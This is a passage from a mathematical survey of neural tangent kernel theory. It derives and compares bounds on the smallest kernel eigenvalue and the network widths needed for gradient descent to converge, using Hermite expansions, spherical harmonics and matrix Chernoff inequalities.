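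*Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia* (Buskulic, Fadili and Quéau, 2025) adds inertia to the training and applies it to inverse problems, in which one tries to recover a signal, such as an image, from a few noisy linear measurements. A network with a fixed random input generates a candidate signal, and training adjusts its weights until the candidate's measurements match the observed ones. If A is the measurement matrix, the Jacobian of the predicted measurements is AJ. When the rows of A are linearly independent, the smallest singular value of AJ is at least the product of the smallest singular values of A and J, so the same proof works with a smaller σ0.

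With inertia, the weights keep some of their velocity, as in the momentum methods that most practitioners use. In the continuous-time model, the gradient determines the acceleration of the weights instead of their velocity, and friction slows them down. For a linear model whose singular values lie between σ and β, plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to (β/σ)², and well-tuned inertia reduces this to a number proportional to β/σ. Inertia complicates the proof because the weights can overshoot and temporarily raise the error. Buskulic and colleagues show that in continuous time the network still reaches zero loss, at the optimal accelerated exponential rate, under a slightly stronger condition on the starting point. They also turn the continuous equation into an algorithm with an adaptive step size and prove that it converges geometrically, but not at the accelerated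 rate.

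## Bounding the smallest singular value for an infinitely wide network

The convergence theorems take σ0 as given. For a two-layer network, σ0 depends on the random starting weights, but less and less so as the network gets wider, because the tangent kernel K at the start is a² times an average over m neurons with independent weights. As m grows, this average approaches its expected value, so K approaches a²Σ, where

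Σ = E[φ'(Xw) φ'(Xw)ᵀ] ⊙ XXᵀ

is the expected kernel. Here w is a single standard Gaussian vector, and φ' acts on each of the n entries of Xw. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, then σ0 tends to a√λ. A network of finite width comes close to this limit once m exceeds a threshold that itself depends on λ.

Taking the expectation removes the weights, and neither the labels nor the width appears in Σ. Only the inputs and the activation remain, and of the inputs only the angles between them matter. If x_i·x_k = ρ, then w·x_i and w·x_k are two standard normal variables g and g' with correlation ρ, and

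Σ_ik = ρ E[φ'(g)φ'(g')].

On the diagonal, ρ = 1, so every diagonal entry is E[φ'(g)²], which is ½ for the ReLU. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed any of its diagonal entries, so λ ≤ ½ in that case. The proof needs a lower bound on λ, which requires that the inputs not be too similar.

### Two inputs

With two inputs and the ReLU, λ has a simple formula. Let θ be the angle between the inputs. A neuron is active on an input if its weight vector lies within 90 degrees of it. In the plane of the two inputs, the directions within 90 degrees of both fill an angle of π − θ out of 2π, and the Gaussian weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction of that plane. A neuron is therefore active on both inputs with probability (π − θ)/(2π). The expected kernel has ½ on the diagonal and cos θ (π − θ)/(2π) off it, so

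λ = ½ − |cos θ|(π − θ)/(2π).

At 60 degrees the off-diagonal entry is ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, and λ = 1/3. At 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees), λ is about 0.018.

For small angles, the smallest eigenvalue λ is approximately θ/(2π). Its eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, which represents opposite errors on the two inputs. These errors shrink mainly through neurons active on exactly one of the inputs, which make up a fraction θ/π of the total. Marreddy and Liu (2026) find the same proportionality to θ for fully connected networks of any fixed depth in which all layers train, in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*.

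Smooth activations give a smaller λ than the ReLU when two inputs are close. The slope of softplus hardly differs between such inputs, so the two rows of the Jacobian differ by an amount proportional to θ, and λ, a squared length, is proportional to θ². At θ = 0.1 radian, λ is about 0.0017 for softplus, a tenth of its value for the ReLU.

### Data for which λ is zero

Two identical inputs make λ zero, just as they make σ0 zero. The effect of opposite inputs, x and −x, depends on the activation. With an odd activation such as tanh, f(−x) = −f(x) for all weights, so a single opposite pair makes λ zero.

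For the ReLU, one opposite pair does no harm. The formula above gives λ = ½ at θ = π, its largest possible value, since no neuron is active on both inputs. Trouble starts when there are many such pairs. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z,

f(x) − f(−x) = (a/√m) Σ_j b_j w_j·x,

which is a linear function of x. In the plane, suppose the data contain the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) together with their opposites. The difference f(x) − f(−x) at the third input must then be 0.6 times the difference at the first plus 0.8 times the difference at the second. The six outputs satisfy this equation for all weights, so λ is zero, and for most labels no exact fit exists. In d dimensions, d + 1 opposite pairs always lead to such an equation. Softplus has the same defect, because log(1 + e^z) − log(1 + e^(−z)) is also z.

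Quantitative theorems therefore usually assume that the inputs are δ-separated, meaning that

min(‖x_i − x_k‖, ‖x_i + x_k‖) ≥ δ > 0

for every pair. This rules out more than necessary, but it is a condition on pairs and so is easy to check. Du and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that λ is positive for the ReLU whenever no two inputs are parallel, though without saying how large it is.

### Expanding the activation in Hermite polynomials

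One way to a numerical bound is to write the slope φ' as a sum of simple functions. The normalised Hermite polynomials begin with

h_0 = 1, h_1 = z, h_2 = (z² − 1)/√2, h_3 = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

For a standard normal variable g, the average of h_r(g)h_s(g) is 1 if r = s and 0 otherwise. For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the average of h_r(g)h_s(g') is ρ^r if r = s and again 0 otherwise. If φ' = Σ_r μ_r h_r, with coefficients μ_r = E[φ'(g)h_r(g)], it follows that E[φ'(g)φ'(g')] = Σ_r μ_r² ρ^r, and hence

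Σ = μ_0² XXᵀ + μ_1² (XXᵀ)^⊙2 + μ_2² (XXᵀ)^⊙3 + …,

where the exponent ⊙k means that each entry is raised to the power k.

Issai Schur proved in 1911 that if A and B are symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, then

λ_min(A ⊙ B) ≥ (min_i B_ii) λ_min(A).

In particular, A ⊙ B has no negative eigenvalues either. Every term of the series is therefore a matrix without negative eigenvalues, and dropping terms can only lower the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi keep the term with the squares:

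λ ≥ μ² σ_min²(X∗X), with μ = μ_1 = E[gφ'(g)].

The matrix X∗X is the row-wise Kronecker product, also called the Khatri-Rao product, of X with itself. Row i contains all d² products of two coordinates of x_i. The inner product of rows i and k is (x_i·x_k)², so (X∗X)(X∗X)ᵀ is (XXᵀ)^⊙2. A network with the activation z²/2 has this matrix as its expected kernel, so the bound compares any other activation with a quadratic one. The constant μ² is 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16 for the ReLU and about 0.043 for softplus.

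A linear activation has a constant slope, so μ is zero and Σ is a multiple of XXᵀ. As in linear regression, Σ then has zero eigenvalues whenever n exceeds d, and adding neurons does not help. The bound is also zero for tanh, because its slope is an even function and so E[gφ'(g)] is zero. The first useful entrywise power of XXᵀ is then the cube.

Even with a suitable activation, the bound is trivial when n exceeds d(d + 1)/2. Each column of X∗X is a product of two coordinates, and the order doesn't matter. For example, the product of coordinates 1 and 2 is the same as the product of coordinates 2 and 1. X∗X therefore has at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct columns, and its rank is at most that number. With d = 100 the limit is 5,050 samples, which is well above the number in the running example. With d = 40 it is 820, so 1,000 samples would be too many.

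Higher powers raise the limit. For every r,

λ ≥ μ_r² σ_min²(X^∗(r+1)),

where the rows of X^∗(r+1) list all products of r + 1 coordinates. For the ReLU and softplus, φ'(z) + φ'(−z) = 1, which makes μ_2, μ_4 and all later even coefficients zero. After the squares, the next available term therefore contains fourth powers. These have 4,421,275 different products for d = 100, but the coefficient for the ReLU falls to 1/(12π) ≈ 0.027, a sixth of the one for the squares.

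For two inputs at 60 degrees, the bound gives 0.12, while the true value is 1/3. At 0.1 radian, it gives 0.0016, while the true value is 0.018. Any bound that uses a single power is loose for close inputs, because the smallest eigenvalue of the k-th power is 1 − |cos θ|^k, which is about kθ²/2 for small θ. The true value is roughly linear in θ for small θ. This comes from the whole series, whose coefficients for the ReLU fall off slowly because its slope jumps at zero.

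For the running example with inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, random-matrix theory suggests that σ_min²(X∗X) is about (1 − √(1000/5050))² ≈ 0.3, so the squares alone give a lower bound on λ of about 0.05. Inner products between distinct inputs are typically about 0.1 in size. Their fourth powers are tiny, so the matrices (XXᵀ)^⊙4, (XXᵀ)^⊙6 and so on are close to the identity. The coefficients of these matrices sum to ½ − ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09, which raises the estimate of λ to about 0.14 and makes σ0 about 0.37a.

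### Bounds from pairwise separation

The Hermite bound replaces λ with the smallest singular value of another matrix, which we must still estimate from the data. A bound in terms of δ depends only on the distances between pairs of inputs and requires no assumption about how the data were generated.

Since XXᵀ has ones on its diagonal, Schur's inequality gives λ ≥ λ_min(E[φ'(Xw)φ'(Xw)ᵀ]), which involves only the slopes. For the ReLU, the task is then to show that for every error vector v of length 1 the sum

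s(w) = Σ_i v_i 1{w·x_i > 0},

taken over the inputs on which a neuron with weights w is active, has a mean square that is not too small. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi do this by isolating one input, refining an earlier argument. Let x_1 be the input with the largest |v_i|, which is at least 1/√n. Consider the weight vectors w that lie so close to the boundary w·x_1 = 0 that reversing the component of w along x_1 switches the neuron on or off for x_1 but for no other input. The reversal changes s(w) by v_1, so at least one of the two values of s(w) has size |v_1|/2 or more. The probability of such a w is at least δ/(12n). Multiplying half this probability by v_1²/4 ≥ 1/(4n) gives

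λ ≥ δ/(100n²).

The argument needs the other inputs to be some distance from −x_1 as well as from x_1. Since x_1 and −x_1 have the same boundary, if −x_1 were also an input, no weight vector could be close to the boundary of x_1 alone.

This bound is positive for any separated data set, but it is very small. In the running example with random inputs, the closest inputs are about 1 apart, so the bound guarantees only λ ≥ 10⁻⁸, while the estimated value of λ is 0.14. The factor 1/n² comes from looking at one input at a time.

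Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, remove the direct dependence on n by treating all inputs together. The length of w does not affect s(w), so w can be a uniformly random point on the unit sphere. The value s(w) is the sum of the v_i over the inputs in the hemisphere centred on w. The map from v to the function s is called the hemisphere transform, and the smallest eigenvalue of the slope matrix is the minimum mean square of s(w) over all v of length 1.

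Spherical harmonics, which play the role on a sphere that sines and cosines play on a circle, make the transform easy to handle. It multiplies each harmonic g_r by a known number κ_r. Let D be the matrix whose entries are the values of N chosen harmonics at the n inputs. The mean square of s is at least the smallest κ_r² times ‖Dv‖². If N is large enough for the given separation, the columns of D are nearly perpendicular and ‖Dv‖² is at least N/2. Including harmonics of higher degree separates closer inputs, but the numbers κ_r shrink as the degree grows. Choosing N to balance the two effects gives, for small δ and d ≥ 3,

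λ ≥ c (1 + d log(1/δ)/log d)^(−3) δ²,

with an absolute constant c. For a fixed dimension, this is δ² up to logarithms.

Karhadkar and colleagues also prove an upper bound by testing the kernel on the two closest inputs. If these are a distance δ' apart, the difference between their rows of the Jacobian has a squared length of order δ', so the smallest eigenvalue is at most of order δ'. This bound depends on ‖x_i − x_k‖ but not on ‖x_i + x_k‖, which is consistent with a single pair of opposite inputs being harmless. The proof relies on special properties of the ReLU, namely that its slope does not depend on the length of w and that the numbers κ_r have explicit formulas. Karhadkar and colleagues expect similar results for piecewise polynomial activations but consider tanh and the sigmoid difficult.

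### The hidden weights and the output weights

The expected kernel Σ belongs to the hidden weights w_j, the only weights that train in the network considered here. If the output weights also trained, each neuron would add one column to the Jacobian, holding its outputs on the n inputs instead of its slopes. The expected kernel of this block is

Σ̃ = E[φ(Xw)φ(Xw)ᵀ],

and the full kernel is the sum of the two. Karhadkar and colleagues study networks in which both layers train, but the lower bound above comes entirely from the hidden block, so it applies when the output weights stay fixed. Their upper bound for the sum also applies, because removing a block cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue.

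The output block is worse conditioned. In its Hermite series, the coefficient of (XXᵀ)^⊙k is 1/k times the hidden block's coefficient. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound for this block, also in terms of σ_min²(X∗X), therefore has half the constant, 1/(4π) for the ReLU. For two inputs 0.1 radian apart, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̃ is about 0.0024, compared with 0.018 for Σ. This is because a neuron's slope jumps when an input crosses its boundary, while its output changes gradually, so two close inputs get nearly the same outputs from every neuron. The hemisphere transform gives a lower bound of order δ⁴ for the output block, compared with δ² for the hidden block, again up to factors that depend on d.

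*Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, January 2026) also concerns the output block. It derives an explicit lower bound on the determinant of the limiting covariance matrix of the network's outputs. For a two-layer network, this matrix is Σ̃ up to scaling and an added constant for the bias. Since the other eigenvalues are bounded, a positive determinant implies a positive smallest eigenvalue. But the determinant is a product of n eigenvalues, so such a bound tends to weaken quickly as n grows. Celli lists the lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue as one obstacle to a better dependence on the number of inputs.

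### How λ depends on n and d

For random data, the bound depends on whether the dimension d grows with the sample size n. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that if the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere and d ≤ n ≤ cd², then with high probability σ_min(X∗X) is at least a constant that does not depend on n or d. The Hermite bound then implies that λ is also at least a constant independent of n and d.

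Higher powers extend this to much larger samples. Inner products between random unit vectors are of order 1/√d, so their k-th powers are of order d^(−k/2). Once d^(k/2) is sufficiently larger than n, the off-diagonal entries in each row of (XXᵀ)^⊙k add up to less than ½, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least ½. If n grows like a fixed power of d, a fixed k suffices and λ stays above a constant. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proves a constant lower bound of this kind for ReLU networks of any fixed depth. It assumes normalised inputs from a broad class of distributions, those for which any function that changes no faster than its input is nearly constant with high probability. Karhadkar and colleagues point out that the result is useful only if d grows at least as fast as log n, while other results for random data need d to grow like √n.

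With d fixed, new inputs must eventually land close to old ones. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that this drives the smallest eigenvalue to zero for a network of any fixed depth. The rate follows from the distance of the closest pair. A sphere in d dimensions has a surface of dimension d − 1, so two random points on it are within δ of each other with probability of order δ^(d−1). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the closest one is typically at a distance of order n^(−2/(d−1)). Putting this into the bounds δ² and δ, Karhadkar and colleagues obtain, up to logarithms,

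n^(−4/(d−1)) ≲ λ ≲ n^(−2/(d−1)).

For n = 1,000 the two expressions are as follows, without constants or logarithms:

| Input dimension d | n^(−4/(d−1)) | n^(−2/(d−1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The last row is above ½, the largest value λ can take for the ReLU, so only the scaling is meaningful. In three dimensions the range covers a factor of 1,000, and by dimension 100 the dependence on n has almost disappeared. Both expressions stay above a positive constant if d grows like log n, and both tend to zero if d grows more slowly. Logarithmic growth is therefore the threshold, up to logarithmic factors in λ itself. In the running example, the full lower bound for uniform data, with its logarithmic factors and a failure probability of 10%, is about 0.027 times an unspecified constant. This is far closer to the estimate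 of 0.14 than 10⁻⁸ is.

Work from 2026 suggests that the upper end of the range is the right one in fixed dimension. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks with biases, which are trainable constants added to each neuron's input, and with data in the unit cube. They bound the smallest eigenvalue above by the order of the closest distance q between two inputs, and below with bump functions. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, with a norm that measures how rough a function is. Place a narrow smooth bump of height v_i at each input x_i, so that no two bumps overlap, and call their sum g. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

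vᵀKv ≥ 1/‖g‖²

for every v of length 1, where K is the expected kernel of the whole network. The narrower the bumps, the larger their norm, and how much larger depends on the smoothness of the functions in the space.

For two-layer ReLU networks with biases, *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) shows that the space is a Sobolev space of order (d + 1)/2, which roughly means that its functions have (d + 1)/2 square-integrable derivatives. In this space the squared norm of g is at most of order 1/q, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order q, which matches the upper bound. For uniform data on the sphere, this suggests a smallest eigenvalue of order n^(−2/(d−1)). In the two-input example, λ is also proportional to the distance, not its square.

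The hemisphere bound is probably weaker because its proof uses more harmonics than necessary. In fixed dimension, using all suitable harmonics up to degree R gives a bound of order 1/R. The proof takes R of order 1/δ², but degrees up to about 1/δ should be enough to tell apart inputs at distance δ. The constants in the Sobolev argument depend on d in an unspecified way, so that argument gives little information about the running example. The explicit factors of Karhadkar and colleagues are more useful there.

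El Khoury and colleagues also extend the hemisphere bound to inputs that do not lie on the sphere. A neuron with bias c computes φ(w·x + c), which is φ applied to the inner product of (w, c) and (x, 1). Appending a coordinate 1 to each input and dividing by the new length puts the data on a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The appended coordinate stays positive, so no two new inputs are opposite, and parallel inputs such as x and 2x now point in different directions. With biases, it is therefore enough that the inputs are distinct.

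### Small eigenvalues and real labels

According to Marreddy and Liu, λ is usually extremely small on real data. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The loss fell quickly, while the guaranteed bound based on the smallest eigenvalue barely fell.

They attribute the discrepancy to the labels. For two inputs at a small angle θ, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is (1, −1)/√2, and the labels have a component in this direction only if they differ. If similar inputs have similar labels, so that |y_1 − y_2| ≤ C‖x_1 − x_2‖ for some constant C, this component is at most about Cθ/√2. When a = 1, the weights must move a distance of e/√λ to remove an error of size e along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. At θ = 0.1 radian, this distance is at most about 0.5 if C = 1, but it would be about 10 if the labels were +1 and −1.

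In experiments on batches of 100 images, Marreddy and Liu found the same pattern across most of the spectrum. The squared component of the labels along an eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, and that of the errors was roughly proportional to the eigenvalue. A proof that gradient descent fits arbitrary labels cannot use this pattern, because it must also cover labels that lie entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ.

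## Carrying the bound over to a random network of finite width

At finite width, K is an average of m independent random matrices, each with mean a²Σ. The convergence theorem needs a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K, σ0². A convenient lower bound to aim for is a²λ/2, half the smallest eigenvalue at infinite width.

A very narrow network can miss this target by chance. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with a = 1 and the ReLU, λ is 0.18, and the four neurons of the earlier example happened to give 0.3. But a random neuron is inactive on both inputs with probability 0.398, so four random neurons are all inactive on both with probability 2.5%. K is then zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights. The mean of σ0² also never exceeds a²λ, because the smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of vᵀKv over vectors v of length 1, and the average of a minimum is at most the minimum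 of the averages.

### Bounding the entries one by one

The most direct way to compare K with its mean is to compare their entries. Du and colleagues took this route in 2018. Entry (i, k) of K/a² is the average over neurons of

(x_i·x_k) φ'(w_j·x_i) φ'(w_j·x_k).

If |φ'| ≤ B, each of these numbers lies between −B² and B². By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent numbers in an interval of length ℓ differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2mt²/ℓ²). Here ℓ = 2B², so this probability is at most 2exp(−mt²/(2B⁴)).

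If no entry of K/a² is off by more than t, the whole matrix is off by at most nt in spectral norm, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least λ − nt. So t = λ/(2n) is small enough. K has n(n + 1)/2 different entries, and adding up their failure probabilities gives

P(σ0² < a²λ/2) ≤ n(n + 1) exp(−mλ²/(8B⁴n²)).

To push this below ε, the width must satisfy

m ≥ (8B⁴n²/λ²) log(n(n + 1)/ε),

which is of order n² log n/λ².

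The running example uses B = 1, which holds for both the ReLU and softplus, and λ = 0.01. This λ is slightly cautious for softplus, since the calculation that gave λ ≈ 0.14 for the ReLU on random inputs gives about 0.014 for softplus. For a failure probability of 1%, the bound requires 1.5 trillion neurons.

Part of this number comes from ignoring the factor x_i·x_k, which is only about 0.1 for most pairs of random inputs. Keeping this factor replaces n² with the sum of the squared entries of XXᵀ, which is about 11,000 here instead of a million. The requirement falls to 16 billion neurons, still far more than anyone would train on 1,000 examples.

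The remaining waste comes from requiring K to stay within λ/2 of its mean in every direction. K fluctuates most along directions in which its mean is large, where such a tight bound is unnecessary.

Suppose a coin lands heads 1% of the time, and we want to be 99% sure of seeing heads in at least 0.5% of the tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the absolute error, guarantees this with about 92,000 tosses, because it allows for fluctuations as large as a fair coin's. Chernoff's inequality uses the fact that heads are rare, and guarantees it with about 3,700. Estimating a small probability p to within a factor of two takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/p, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a number proportional to 1/p².

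### The matrix Chernoff inequality

Chernoff's inequality has a version for matrices. Let A_1, …, A_m be independent random symmetric n by n matrices without negative eigenvalues, and let none of them have an eigenvalue above R. If μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the mean of their sum Y, then

P(λ_min(Y) ≤ μ/2) ≤ n e^(−μ/(8R)).

The proof follows the one for numbers, except at one point. For any s > 0, the number e^(−sλ_min(Y)) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix e^(−sY), and so at most its trace. Markov's inequality then gives

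P(λ_min(Y) ≤ μ/2) ≤ e^(sμ/2) E[tr e^(−sY)].

If the A_j were numbers, e^(−sY) would split into a product of independent factors. Matrices that do not commute give no such product. Joel Tropp found a way around this with a theorem that Elliott Lieb proved in 1973, which implies

E[tr e^(−sY)] ≤ tr exp(Σ_j log E[e^(−sA_j)]).

The convex function e^(−sx) lies below the line 1 − gx on the interval from 0 to R, where g = (1 − e^(−sR))/R. Hence E[e^(−sA_j)] is at most I − gE[A_j], which is at most exp(−gE[A_j]). The trace is therefore at most tr exp(−gE[Y]) ≤ ne^(−gμ). Choosing s = (log 2)/R gives g = 1/(2R), and the whole exponent becomes (½ log 2 − ½)μ/R ≈ −0.153μ/R, slightly better than −μ/(8R).

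In the network, A_j = (a²/m)D_jXXᵀD_j, where the diagonal matrix D_j holds the slopes of neuron j. This matrix is a constant times D_jX multiplied by its own transpose, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Its largest eigenvalue is at most R = a²B²‖X‖²/m, because D_j stretches no vector by more than B. The mean of the sum is a²Σ, so μ = a²λ. The output scale a cancels, and the result is

P(σ0² ≤ a²λ/2) ≤ n exp(−mλ/(8B²‖X‖²)).

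A width of

m ≥ (8B²‖X‖²/λ) log(n/ε)

is therefore enough. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove the bound this way, with 1/10 in place of 1/8.

For random data with n = 1,000 and d = 100, ‖X‖² is about (1 + √10)² ≈ 17.3. With λ = 0.01 and a failure probability of 1%, matrix Chernoff asks for about 160,000 neurons, roughly nine million times fewer than the entrywise bound. The gap widens as λ shrinks:

| Value of λ | Neurons by Hoeffding | Neurons by matrix Chernoff |
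|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (estimate for the ReLU) | 7.5 billion | 11,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 trillion | 160,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ (guaranteed by pairwise separation alone) | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 160 billion |

The last row shows that a poor lower bound on λ ruins even the better argument, although the network itself may be well behaved.

In general the factor 1/λ cannot be avoided. For the ReLU and two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radian, λ is 0.018. If no neuron is active on exactly one of the inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of K/a² is at most 1 − cos 0.1 = 0.005, which is below λ/2. A random neuron is active on exactly one input with probability 0.1/π, so the network needs about 140 neurons, or 2.6/λ, to have at least one such neuron with probability 99%. The matrix Chernoff bound requires about 4,600 neurons here, so it has the right dependence on λ but a constant about 30 times too large.

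Asking for 90% of a²λ instead of half would change the exponent from −0.153μ/R to −0.0052μ/R, which multiplies the required width by 30. But it would increase σ0² in the convergence theorem by less than a factor of two.

### What random data require

For random inputs with n ≥ d, ‖X‖² is of order n/d. As long as λ stays above a constant, the condition on the width becomes

md ≥ C n log n,

where C depends on λ and B. The number of trainable weights thus needs to exceed the number of training examples by only a logarithm and a constant. Since md ≥ n is necessary, the condition is the best possible apart from these factors. Bartlett and colleagues state it in this form for Gaussian inputs and smooth activations whose low-degree Hermite coefficients are all nonzero. Converted to inputs of length 1, their bound makes σ0 at least a constant times a, provided that n grows no faster than a fixed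 power of d.

The constant is not small. For the ReLU in the running example, 11,000 neurons have 1.1 million weights, while parameter counting asks for 1,000.

In low dimension the exponent of n itself changes, because λ shrinks as the number of inputs on the sphere grows. Karhadkar and colleagues put their lower bound on λ into the matrix Chernoff inequality and find that, for uniform data on the sphere, md of order n^(1+4/(d−1)) suffices, up to logarithmic factors. This is n³ for d = 3 and n² for d = 5, but only n^1.04 for d = 100. If λ decays like n^(−2/(d−1)), as the 2026 results on Sobolev spaces suggest, the exponents for d = 3 and d = 5 drop to 2 and 1.5.

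### The kernel just above the counting bound

Matrix Chernoff gives only a lower bound of λ/2 on the smallest eigenvalue. For inputs uniform on the sphere, Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, determine this eigenvalue exactly in the limit of large n, d and m. Their starting weights are uniform on a sphere rather than Gaussian, which makes little difference in high dimension and none for the slopes of the ReLU.

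Suppose that n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for some whole number ℓ ≥ 1, with a logarithmic margin at the ends, and that md exceeds n by a power of log(md). Then for a = 1 the smallest eigenvalue of K tends to

v = μ_ℓ² + μ_(ℓ+1)² + μ_(ℓ+2)² + …,

where the μ_r are the Hermite coefficients of the slope φ'. This fits the series for Σ in the previous section. The entrywise powers of XXᵀ above the ℓ-th are close to the identity matrix, and each adds its coefficient to every eigenvalue. The lower powers have rank below n, so they add nothing along some directions.

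With 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, ℓ is 1, and v is the variance of the slope at a random input, which is ¼ for the ReLU. The earlier estimate of 0.14 is lower because n is a tenth of d². At that ratio, the smallest eigenvalue of (XXᵀ)^⊙2 is about 0.3, and it approaches 1 only when n is much smaller than d².

The formula also shows how much the choice of activation matters once n exceeds d². For the ReLU, v drops from 0.25 to 0.09. For softplus, it drops from 0.043 to 0.0007, because nearly all the variance of its slope comes from the linear coefficient μ_1. Matrix Chernoff then requires over 60 times as many neurons per unit of ‖X‖² for softplus as before.

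Montanari and Zhong obtain the limit by showing that, for every vector v and with probability close to 1,

(1 − η) vᵀΣv ≤ vᵀKv ≤ (1 + η) vᵀΣv,

with η of order √(n/(md)) up to logarithms when n ≥ d. The error is relative in every direction, so the bound controls all the eigenvalues of K at once, large and small. It also covers activations with unbounded slopes, for which B is infinite and the simple Chernoff argument fails. As a condition on the width alone it is no weaker than md ≥ C n log n, since the theorem does not specify its power of the logarithm.

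The logarithm seems unnecessary in simulations. Montanari and Zhong fixed d = 20, drew random inputs and random ReLU neurons, and varied both n and the number of weights md. For each pair they recorded how often K was singular in 10 repetitions. K stopped being singular almost exactly where md reached n. The linearised network, whose outputs depend on the weights only through the initial Jacobian, began to fit the training labels perfectly at the same threshold. The experiment did not train the network itself and tested only whether K is invertible. Just past the threshold, the smallest eigenvalue of K may be positive but far below a²λ/2.

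Even bare invertibility has a consequence for the real network. If K is invertible, the linearised network can fit any labels, using functions of the form (u_j·x)φ'(w_j·x) with suitable vectors u_j. Each of these is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of

[φ((w_j + εu_j)·x) − φ((w_j − εu_j)·x)]/(2ε),

which is the output of two neurons with large and opposite output weights. So a two-layer network with 2m neurons can fit any n labels as accurately as one likes once md exceeds n by a power of a logarithm. The construction needs huge output weights, and nothing suggests that gradient descent would find it.

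Montanari and Zhong prove a converse for networks whose weights have size at most W, with Gaussian inputs and random ±1 labels. If such a network gets clearly more than half of the labels right by a margin of at least δ, then md must be at least of order n/log(Wd/δ). So when the weights are of reasonable size, parameter counting gives the right order, up to the logarithm, for what the network can fit by any method, as well as for its Jacobian.

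### The output weights

If we trained only the output weights, the Jacobian would be the n by m matrix Φ of the neurons' outputs φ(w_j·x_i), apart from the factor a/√m. Φ can have rank n only if m ≥ n, so the running example would need at least 1,000 neurons instead of 10.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that

m ≥ C n log² n/λ̃

neurons are enough, where λ̃ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̃, the expected kernel for the output weights, and C depends on the activation. The smallest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ is then about mλ̃/2 or more, with high probability.

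The proof again uses matrix Chernoff, which needs a bound R on the largest eigenvalue of each term. Neuron j contributes the matrix φ(Xw_j)φ(Xw_j)ᵀ, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is ‖φ(Xw_j)‖², and no constant bounds this for all neurons because the Gaussian weights w_j can be arbitrarily long. The proof therefore discards every neuron with ‖φ(Xw_j)‖ above a cutoff of order √(n log n). The matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so removing some of them can only lower the smallest eigenvalue of the sum, and a lower bound for the remaining neurons also holds for the full sum. Few neurons exceed the cutoff, and discarding them lowers λ̃ by at most 6B/n^100. For the remaining neurons, R is of order n log n, and the second logarithm comes from the factor n in front of the exponential in the Chernoff bound.

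Karhadkar and colleagues let the cutoff depend on λ̃ and get m of order (n/λ̃) log(n/λ̃) log(n/ε). They also need a cutoff for the hidden weights, because their output weights are Gaussian and the square of an output weight multiplies each term. Output weights b_j = ±1 avoid this complication because their squares equal 1.

The two layers differ in R. A typical term for the output weights has a single nonzero eigenvalue, about n/2 for the ReLU. A term for the hidden weights has up to d nonzero eigenvalues, and the largest is at most ‖X‖², which is of order n/d. For the running example, the Hermite series gives λ̃ ≈ 0.036 for the ReLU. Taking R to be n/2 and ignoring the cutoff, matrix Chernoff requires roughly 1.3 million neurons, over 100 times as many as for the hidden weights. But each neuron now has one trainable weight instead of 100, so the two requirements are nearly equal in trainable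 weights, at 1.3 million for the output layer and 1.1 million for the hidden layer.

Training only the output weights is linear regression on Φ, so gradient descent reaches zero loss once Φ has rank n. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi use this as a baseline. Up to logarithms, m of order n is enough for Φ to have rank n, so a theorem about training the hidden weights adds something new only if it covers much narrower networks.

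Hidden weights lose their advantage when there is only one input. Buskulic, Quéau and Fadili (2023), in *Convergence Guarantees of Overparametrized Wide Deep Inverse Prior*, study a network that turns a single random input u into n outputs and trains only the hidden weights. Neuron j affects the outputs only through the number w_j·u, so changing its d weights can move the outputs only along V_j, the neuron's vector of random output weights. Its contribution to the kernel is φ'(w_j·u)²V_jV_jᵀ, which has rank one and norm of order n. The mean of V_jV_jᵀ is the identity, so the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel is the mean of φ'(w_j·u)², and the proof requires no condition on the data. A matrix Chernoff bound then gives a width of order n log n, which matches the width for output weights up to a logarithmic factor.

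### Deeper networks

In deeper networks the terms of the kernel are no longer independent, because all neurons of a layer receive the same random outputs from the layer below, but the conditions on the width look similar. Karhadkar and colleagues summarise the main results. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, by Nguyen, Mondelli and Montúfar, shows that for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, one layer of width of order n is enough, up to logarithms, if the others are at least as wide as a power of log n. Banerjee and co-authors also proved in 2023 that a width linear in n suffices.

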